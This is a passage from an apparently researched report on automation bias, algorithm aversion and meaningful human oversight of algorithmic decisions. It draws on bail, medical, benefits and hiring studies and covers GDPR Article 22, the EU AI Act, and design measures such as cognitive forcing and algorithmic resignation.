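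A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10 percent of workers had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. Paying people to try harder also can't help them catch an error they don't know how to recognize.

Time pressure has a similar effect to effort, because it makes checking harder. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI's weight in the final estimate was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. In each condition, experts reversed 19 correct judgments after wrong advice. Their reversed judgments were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

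People may also follow a system because they trust it more than it deserves. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that such trust strongly predicted whether people followed advice that contradicted information right in front of them. When the information was harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered more. This suggests that too much trust better explains the strong form of automation bias, while avoiding effort better explains the weak form.

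The teachers' answers give some evidence that trust plays a role, but they are hard to interpret. Goulas and colleagues estimate that beliefs about the grader's ability explain 73 percent of the AI label's effect on harsh grades. But they asked about these beliefs after the teachers had chosen a grade, so some teachers may have been justifying their choice. The paper is also inconsistent about what the teachers believed. In one place it reports that they rated the algorithm as less able than the human grader, and in another that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability when the grade was harsh.

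It isn't clear whether experience protects people from automation bias. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but Mosier and others found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a study of mammograms in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

### Following advice for self-protection

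Someone may follow a recommendation because doing so will be easier to defend if things go wrong. The judge in the invented example released a defendant once the legislature shared the blame, although the recommendation hadn't changed her estimate of the risk. Albright looked for signs of this motive in the decisions of Kentucky judges.

The state's 2011 law is an unusually good test, because it added recommendations to risk levels that judges could already hear. If recommendations matter only because they contain information about risk, adding one should have changed nothing. If they also reduce the blame for a bad outcome, judges should have become more lenient toward the defendants who got a recommendation, but not toward high-risk defendants, who got none.

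Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 and compared how decisions changed for defendants just below and just above the cutoff for a recommendation. The two groups had almost the same risk. Release without money bail increased by around 40 percent for defendants just below the cutoff.

However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in these marginal cases. The rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, even though a "low risk" label can't have given judges much new information about them.

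The results fit the idea that judges were protecting themselves, but Albright didn't measure what they were afraid of. Some judges may have thought the legislature had the right to decide how much risk the public should bear and they had a duty to respect its choice. Both explanations predict more leniency in the same cases.

Self-protection can also make officials harsher. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Officials who remember that case have a reason to follow the next harsh recommendation, regardless of what else is in the file.

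A judge who does this may have read the whole file and noticed the system's mistake, but decided that correcting it wasn't worth the risk to her career. In that case she doesn't have automation bias, and teaching her to spot errors wouldn't help. The institution would have to change what happens to judges whose reasonable overrides turn out badly.

### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a system's advice even though that advice is more accurate than one's own judgment. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than people.

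Anyone who stops using a system after seeing it make a mistake won't use even a very good one for long. A system that is right 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a person who is right 80 percent of the time then ignores the system, they will get 15 more cases wrong out of every 100 than if they had kept following it.

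People can also neglect advice without disliking its source. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

Suppose half the patients who get an X-ray have pneumonia, and a radiologist and an AI each diagnose it correctly 80 percent of the time. If both say a patient has pneumonia and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or 94 percent. But if they always misread the same X-rays, the AI's agreement adds nothing, and the chance that they are right is only 80 percent. A radiologist who wrongly assumed independence would be much too confident, and might skip a test that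 could have revealed their shared mistake. The same radiologist might give the AI too little weight when it disagreed with her, and keep a wrong answer.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI working alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

People may neglect advice partly because they are overconfident. In the pathology experiment, experts who had been more confident in their first estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though the result was only just statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues also describe the experts as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not it was correct. Experience and confidence might therefore make people less likely to adopt a system's errors, but also less likely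 to accept its corrections.

### How one person can make both mistakes

A person who can't tell good advice from bad will often show both automation bias and neglect of advice, even though the two sound like opposites. Suppose a person is right 80 percent of the time, a system is right 95 percent of the time, and the person follows the system in half of their disagreements, chosen at random. The person then abandons half of the correct first judgments that the system contradicts, which looks like automation bias, and keeps half of the wrong ones that the system would have corrected, which looks like algorithm aversion. This gives a final accuracy of 87.5 percent, which is higher than the person's own but lower than the system's.

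If this person became more willing to follow the system, they would show less aversion but more automation bias, and the reverse if they became less willing. They can reduce both only by getting better at recognizing when the system is wrong, as the staff of the child-maltreatment hotline apparently did when a fault produced incorrect risk scores.

The same person may also react differently at different times. Someone who has used a reliable system for months may stop checking it and miss several errors. After a glaring failure, they may refuse to use it even where it still performs better than they do. Reactions can also depend on the content of the advice. The Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet they raised a harsh grade by less when they thought an algorithm had given it.

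The best attitude toward an AI system depends on how often the system is wrong. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their workers about AI a week before the task. Workers with a favorable view of AI missed more of its errors. Skeptical workers rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. However, more than half of the figures the researchers used for scoring were wrong, which favored skeptics. The researchers recommend measuring attitudes toward AI and choosing a diverse group of reviewers.

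Suppose a trusting reviewer misses 50 percent of wrong figures and rejects 15 percent of correct ones, while a skeptical reviewer misses 35 percent and rejects 25 percent. With four wrong figures out of seven, as in the experiment, the trusting reviewer is right 65 percent of the time and the skeptic 69 percent. If only 5 percent of the figures are wrong, the trusting reviewer is right 83 percent of the time and the skeptic 75 percent. A training course that turned the trusting reviewer into the skeptic would look like a success in the experiment but would cause more mistakes in an office whose system was usually right.

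## Human control in name and in fact

Many laws try to protect people from faulty algorithms by requiring a person to approve or review the decisions. That person may trust the algorithm too much or too little to tell which decisions are wrong. They may also recognize an error but be unable to correct it because of how the institution has set up their job.

### In, on and over the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human *in the loop* as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. Someone *on the loop* oversees the process. A Kentucky bail judge is in the loop, because the defendant stays in jail until the judge rules. An officer would be on the loop if software released defendants by itself unless the officer, watching the list, stopped a release.

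*Over the loop* has no settled meaning. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) uses it for a supervisor who can take over from the system, which is much the same as *on the loop*. Others use it for the people who choose a system, set its goals and can withdraw it. In Kentucky that would be the legislature, which chose the cutoff for recommending release. The second meaning is more useful because it covers people who influence every case even though they don't decide individual cases.

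### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists common but unreliable assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Organizations assume, for example, that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have the authority to decide. These assumptions are reasonable only if reviewers have enough time, information, competence and authority, and face no penalty for disagreeing with the system.

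The most obvious problem is often a lack of time. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites an estimate that an EU border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveler is legitimate. The driver of a partly self-driving car typically needs about 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. If an alarm sounded five seconds before a crash, the driver would formally be in charge before they were ready to drive. Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems that include people only as a rubber stamp.

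A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system. A clerk who sees only a fraud score has nothing to compare it with, and an explanation of the score may not help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

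Competence includes knowing both the subject and the system. In Spain's Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence between partners. According to the EDPS, many of them reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores and weren't sure how to use them. Even a well-trained reviewer may struggle, since institutions often adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff do. Green points out that judging the quality of such a prediction is harder than making one.

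Reviewers may have formal authority that they can't use in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors. Advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm.

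Rewards for speed can have the same effect as penalties for overrides. Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

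A reviewer with all of these advantages could still use them badly. The EDPS therefore adds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", meaning they try to reduce the risks to the people affected. It cites field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair system's recommendations than the other system's, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. These reviewers had some control over the results, but it didn't reliably protect applicants.

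Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer has real control. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 percent of the time. If a hypothetical system of this kind were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, an officer who overrode exactly those 50 would agree with it 95 percent of the time. An officer who overrode 50 cases at random would agree just as often, but would correct only two or three errors and add about 47. Requiring officers to disagree more often would therefore not show that they had read the files.

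### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a broader test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. "Meaningful human control" had become a popular demand in debates about autonomous weapons, although nobody agreed on what it required. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory that control depends on responding to reasons. Their version has two conditions:

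- *Tracking*: the system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: for any result, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a benefits office wants to stop payments only to families who aren't entitled to them. Its system stops payments whenever a family's tax record shows more income than the family reported. If an employer has sent the tax office the wrong figure, the system still stops the payments, so it doesn't track the office's reason for stopping them. Adding a clerk who approves every recommendation doesn't change that, but if the clerk reads the payslip and continues the payments, the system and clerk together respond to whether the family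 is entitled.

Tracing can fail even when several capable people are involved. The designers may know that the system can't handle incorrect tax records but not that the office relies on it to stop payments, while the office's managers may know how they use it but not about this weakness. Neither group understands enough to answer for the result, and adding a clerk who understands even less wouldn't help.

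On this account, control doesn't require a person to take part in every decision. A well-designed system could respond to the right reasons by itself, and its designers could answer for what it does. But the tracking condition leaves unclear whose reasons count when people disagree. Robodebt, for example, responded quite well to managers' wish to recover money quickly but very badly to claimants' wish for correct debt notices.

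### Forty-one policies

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They comprised 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two kinds of controversial American risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and one in child welfare. They took three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Twelve of these give people a right to ask for human intervention after the decision.
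- Fourteen emphasize human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition.

Green's first criticism of these policies is that people can't provide the oversight they require. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions, read literally, doesn't apply if a clerk clicks "approve". A right to request human review afterwards places the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may not know about the right. Policies that rely on discretion assume that people will override the system in the right cases, but people often fail to do so. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times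 as often as they were.

None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines it precisely, but Green finds three requirements in them. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Most judges can already disagree with risk scores. Explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. People who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing.

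This evidence leaves room for useful human oversight of algorithms. The child-maltreatment hotline's screeners provided some, as Green acknowledges, and so did the more skilled bail judges. Green also says that how much oversight could improve is an open question. But a legislature that requires human review can't assume that the reviewers will do it well.

The second charge is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. The court could answer that a score may tip a close case without deciding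 it alone, but it would then need to show that the score is accurate enough to justify adding time to someone's sentence, which it can't do by pointing to the judge's discretion.

Green thinks officials should improve or stop using a system that they trust only if people override it often. Even perfect oversight wouldn't solve every problem, since a reviewer who corrected all of a facial recognition system's mistakes would make it a more effective tool for unjust surveillance.

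### Who gets the blame

Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies that had produced the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The chief and the companies had more influence than the detective over whether Detroit used such a system.

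The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator who had only limited control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, protecting the technology and the organization behind it.

The operator may still deserve some of the blame. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Green likewise thinks operators shouldn't be immune, but that their responsibility depends on whether anyone could reasonably expect them to do the job.

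In a moral crumple zone, a person gets the blame for the algorithm's mistake, which is the reverse of agency laundering. An organization can also claim the benefits of both the algorithm and the person. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

### Expecting the best of both

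In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of tasks that people do better than machines and tasks that machines do better. Engineers call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The lists make it seem easy to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person who has the missing strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this the *MABA-MABA trap*.

Crootof and colleagues warn, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that combining people and machines can easily produce "the worst of both worlds". Each affects the other's work. A system may be fast and consistent, and a caseworker may notice unusual circumstances. But if the caseworker has to approve each case, the system has to wait for her. If she hurries to keep up, she has less time to notice anything unusual. If her overrides depend on her mood, the decisions are no longer consistent either.

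They recommend deciding what a person in the loop is for before adding one. The person may be there to correct errors, slow the process down, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility for the result. These roles require different knowledge and powers. An officer who explains a refusal to a claimant needs to know the reasons but may not need the power to change the decision. An officer who corrects errors needs that power, and an institution that expects her to take responsibility shouldn't deny it to her.

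### Apparent and actual involvement

A claimant usually can't see which of these roles an official has. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore separate whether a person influences a decision from whether someone appears to:

| | A person influences the decision | Nobody influences the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
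| **Nobody appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A *skeuomorph* is a design feature that imitates an earlier technology, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. In skeuomorphic humanity, the person is the decorative feature. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a driver who tries to register a car by showing an insurance card on a phone. The clerk says the card has to be on paper. The driver thinks a good argument or an emotional appeal might work, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

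The driver in this example wastes time persuading someone who can't help, and might have complained to the agency instead if a machine had refused the card. The clerk's presence also misleads the public, because voters may assume that somebody is making sensible exceptions and not ask whether the agency should automate these decisions.

*Faux automation* misdirects complaints too. Social media users who think an algorithm removed their post will demand a better algorithm, although the person who removed it may have had poor training or too little time. Faux automation also hides how companies treat these workers. Some systems mix both kinds of deception. When Google introduced Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to make reservations, it sounded human and didn't say it was a machine. Google later admitted that people had started about 25 percent of the calls and had stepped in during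 about 15 percent of those the machine started.

The appearance of human involvement can still be worth something. Many people would want a person to tell them that they are dying, whatever produced the diagnosis. A benefits office could have someone deliver bad news kindly. That person should say that they can't change the decision and explain who can, so that the claimant isn't misled.

### Reviewing the system before anyone uses it

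Green wants governments to rely less on the person who reviews an algorithm's output and more on the people who oversee how the algorithm is used. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a report justifying its choice. The agency would have to show that the algorithm doesn't cross a "red line", such as violating basic rights, and then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

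If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide with little or no human involvement. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would test this in experiments, usually with members of the public first and then with the professionals who would use the system. It would also have to monitor overrides after launch, for instance to check for racial disparities.

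The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments, and respond to them, as US federal agencies already do with new regulations.

There are several objections to this plan. A test may not predict what happens in an office, because reviewers may get ten minutes per case in the experiment but only two minutes per case a year later. Monitoring would help, but only if somebody acted on the results. The plan is also stricter with algorithms than with people. Bail judges don't have to prove that they make good decisions before they start, and if a court spends two years testing a better system, defendants go without it during that time. Green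 replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping everything else the same, since an agency could pursue other reforms.

Public approval has its own problems. Residents of Flint rejected a tool that was good at finding dangerous pipes, and a majority could also approve a tool that mostly harms a minority. An approved report might falsely reassure people, as a human reviewer can. Approving a system also doesn't correct mistakes in individual cases, so Catherine Taylor would still need a person or procedure that could correct her background check. The plan works better alongside case-by-case review than in place of it, and Green doesn't propose removing human oversight altogether.

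### The law in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Official guidance from 2018 says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

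In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for someone who was then refused a loan. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the ruling applies even if the person responsible for the final decision has real power to decide otherwise.

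The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve decisions without reviewing them, but it leaves them unsure how much they can rely on a score. A loan officer who knows that a score is more accurate than her own judgment may have good reason to follow it almost every time. Her decisions could then count as automated, even though she thinks carefully about when to trust the score.

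The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and criminal justice. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't name algorithm aversion, and they suggest that legislators may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power from people to machines.

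Article 14 puts the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, who controls only some of its causes. A provider can improve the screen and the instructions. The *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital or benefits office, controls the workload, training and working conditions. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers have to counter the causes they control.

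Article 14 requires effective oversight as well as awareness, so Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that a provider can comply just by putting a warning on the screen. They would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI, including research on biases other than automation bias.

Enforcing the duty will be difficult, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Suppose a hiring system's provider promises that women's chances of an interview will be at least 80 percent of men's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so women's chances are only 75 percent of men's, and the overseer approves the list. She may have trusted the system too much, or decided that a difference of one person among twenty applicants isn't evidence of unfairness. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists,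 who could examine the training materials and when overseers approved decisions.

The Act also exempts some systems in these sensitive areas from the high-risk category if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they aren't meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can make people rely too much on such a system. Following the AI Act also doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR, because an overseer can be well aware of automation bias and still base the decision on the score.

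Most of these duties aren't in force yet, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

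### Two hundred cases a day

Suppose a benefits office employs a reviewer to review 200 of a system's recommendations in a seven-hour day. Approving a case takes her 90 seconds, so approving all 200 would take five hours. Overriding one takes 15 minutes more, because she has to write a justification and call her supervisor, so she has time for eight overrides. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, it makes ten mistakes a day, and she can't correct them all even if she recognizes every one immediately.

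She probably won't recognize the mistakes. In 90 seconds she can read the system's summary, but not the payslips and letters that might contradict it. If a full file takes ten minutes to read, she could read 42 in a day by doing nothing else. If she chose them at random, she would come across about two of the ten mistakes.

A course on automation bias wouldn't change these numbers. She may know benefits law well and still not know that the system misreads irregular wages, because nobody has told her. She has the authority to override it, but every override puts her further behind. Her manager sees only how many cases she has finished, so a colleague who approves everything will look more productive.

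The arrangement also does poorly on tracking and tracing. For most families, the result depends on the summary rather than on whether they are entitled to the money. The manager knows about the target of 200 and the designers know about the irregular wages, but neither knows about both, and the reviewer has to sign for a result that none of them fully understands. A family that receives a letter with the reviewer's name on it will reasonably assume that she read their file.

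Under Article 22, a family could argue that her approval is a token gesture and that the decision was solely automated. If a law authorizes such decisions, the dispute would be about whether that law provides suitable safeguards. If the office's system counts as high-risk, the AI Act would also require the office, from December 2027, to give her the necessary training, authority and support. The Act sets no maximum number of cases, so a court would have to decide whether 200 a day allows effective oversight.

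The office's records would show that she opened the file and approved it 90 seconds later. Her employer could present this as proof that she was careless. But 200 such approvals a day are also evidence that the office didn't give her time to review each file carefully.

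## Designing decisions so that judgment stays in use

The benefits reviewer with 200 cases a day would catch more mistakes if she had more time, but her office could also change how she works with the system. It could show her the system's recommendations in only some cases, or only after she has formed her own view. It could change what she sees on the screen, how much trouble an override causes her, and what her manager measures. Each change helps protect her judgment but has a drawback, usually lost time or accuracy.

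### Which cases get advice

An organization can deliberately withhold or limit a system's help so that people decide unaided. In *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) call this *algorithmic resignation*. An organization might do this because the system is uncertain about a case or has never seen one like it. The decision might also depend on the user, since junior doctors, for example, may benefit more from advice than senior ones. Or the organization might follow a general policy, like a law firm that allows ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients.

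Suppose a system decides 900 of 1,000 cases correctly. It marks 100 cases as uncertain and gets only 54 of them right, so it gets 846 of the 900 unmarked cases right. A reviewer working alone is right 75 percent of the time. If she follows the system in the unmarked cases and decides the uncertain 100 herself, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 921.

This gain depends on withholding advice in the cases the system is likely to get wrong. If the 100 cases had been picked at random, the system would have been right in about 90 of them, and withholding its advice would have led to 15 fewer correct decisions. Cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. If the reviewer is right in only half of the uncertain cases, she does slightly worse than the system would have.

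Withholding advice protects unaided judgment and gives people regular practice at it, which may limit deskilling. It can also help an organization comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because a loan officer who never sees a score can't base her decision on it. But a reviewer who doesn't know that the system withholds advice on strange cases may take the lack of advice to mean that nothing is wrong, when she would otherwise look harder.

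Bhatt and Sargeant also include milder measures, such as a reminder of the organization's policy or a warning that a prediction is uncertain. Their article is a proposal and doesn't test any of these.

### Who may override, and by how much

In the bail study, most judges did worse than the algorithm but a minority did better. A court could therefore let only the better judges override it. Under such *selective discretion*, people keep the power to override only if enough of their past overrides were right, which means more than half if both kinds of error do equal harm.

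An office needs a long record of overrides to tell whether an officer improves on the system. Suppose 12 of an officer's 20 overrides were right. That is 60 percent, but the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so her true rate could easily be below half. If she keeps that rate over 100 overrides, the margin falls to just under 10 points, and the office can be fairly confident that she improves on the system. Some officers will also look skilled by luck. If 100 officers each had an even chance of being right on every override, about six would get at least 14 of their first 20 right.

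When a judge overrides the algorithm to jail a defendant, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released, so the override can't count toward the judge's record. The court could get some of the missing information by asking judges without discretion to write down what they would have done. If a judge would have jailed someone the court releases, the court can see whether her worry was justified. This would also give those judges a way to earn discretion.

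Giving only some officers discretion creates a fairness problem, because people can't choose who handles their case. Suppose Ruth and Carol have identical claims, but Ruth's officer may override the system and Carol's may not. Carol's officer can't change the result, whatever she tells him on the phone. The office could let him refer unusual cases to Ruth's officer, but this would take longer and would work only if he recognized that Carol's case was unusual.

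A good average record can also hide bad treatment of one group. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarize two studies with opposite results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screened reports of child maltreatment, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward would have been 20 percent under the algorithm alone, and the staff narrowed it to 9 percent. In Albright's study of Kentucky, judges were more likely to override recommendations of leniency for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An office that grants discretion based on past overrides would therefore have to check the results for each group, and each group's record would be shorter and less certain than the whole.

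The office could instead let everyone depart from the system, but only slightly. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even by a small amount.

Limiting adjustments also limits the damage caused by bad ones. If a caseworker may move a risk score by at most 5 points out of 100, her final score can be at most 5 points further from the truth than the system's. But if a family scores 80 instead of 20 because the system used somebody else's record, she can only lower the score to 75. Small adjustments would have been useless to Catherine Taylor, who needed the office to throw out her background check. In yes-or-no decisions, small adjustments matter only near the cutoff. On Kentucky's old checklist, a one-point change could have moved a defendant from 14 points to 13 and triggered a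 recommendation for release, but it would not have changed the recommendation for a defendant with 18.

### When advice appears

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to either answer first and then see the AI's suggestion, when they could revise their answer, wait for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation, or got no AI help.

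The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. The simulated AI was right on 75 percent of the meals. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace.

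| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used forcing were still far less accurate than people who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people were right on roughly 72 percent of the rest when they saw advice immediately and 67 percent with forcing. Forcing may therefore have led people to reject some good advice too.

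Buçinca and colleagues also report that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On average, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, both groups got better at picking the ingredient to replace, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at choosing the whole replacement.

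Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians used an AI to classify heart sounds while researchers lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 percent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of them mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

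One group of physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this didn't improve their performance, and in the last block they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong in every case in that block, so every correct answer was an override. The sounds and images also deliberately contradicted each other. Physicians whose first answer was wrong may have been reluctant to change it, although these figures can't show that. Only 48 physicians took part, so the 13-point gap could also be partly chance. In addition, 38 percent of them were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. Still, the trial is evidence against relying on an answer-first rule to catch a malfunctioning system.

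In a forcing design, the choice of question may matter as much as the delay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out the steps it would follow. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the task feel more demanding. Doing both may have been useless or even harmful. Yet people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so an office that chose a design based on staff preference might choose badly.

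### What the advice shows

An explanation is most useful if it makes the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five earlier experiments, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. A link to the payslip line that conflicts with a family's claim would probably help the benefits reviewer more than a paragraph on how the system calculates fraud risk.

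Warning people that an AI can be wrong is an easier measure to adopt. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which color was more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 images and was wrong about 10, all of the same kind.

In their first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. This group misclassified 13 percent of the images that came with wrong advice. A second group heard that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct and misclassified 20 percent of such images. A third group heard nothing about accuracy and misclassified 29 percent. The difference between the first two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger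 evidence for telling people how often the AI is wrong than for any particular wording.

A second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, error rates were about 17 percent with the warning and 30 percent without it. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people and added a group that had no AI, the warning made almost no difference. The error rate was 32 percent with the warning and 35 percent without it, compared with 4 percent in the group that had no AI.

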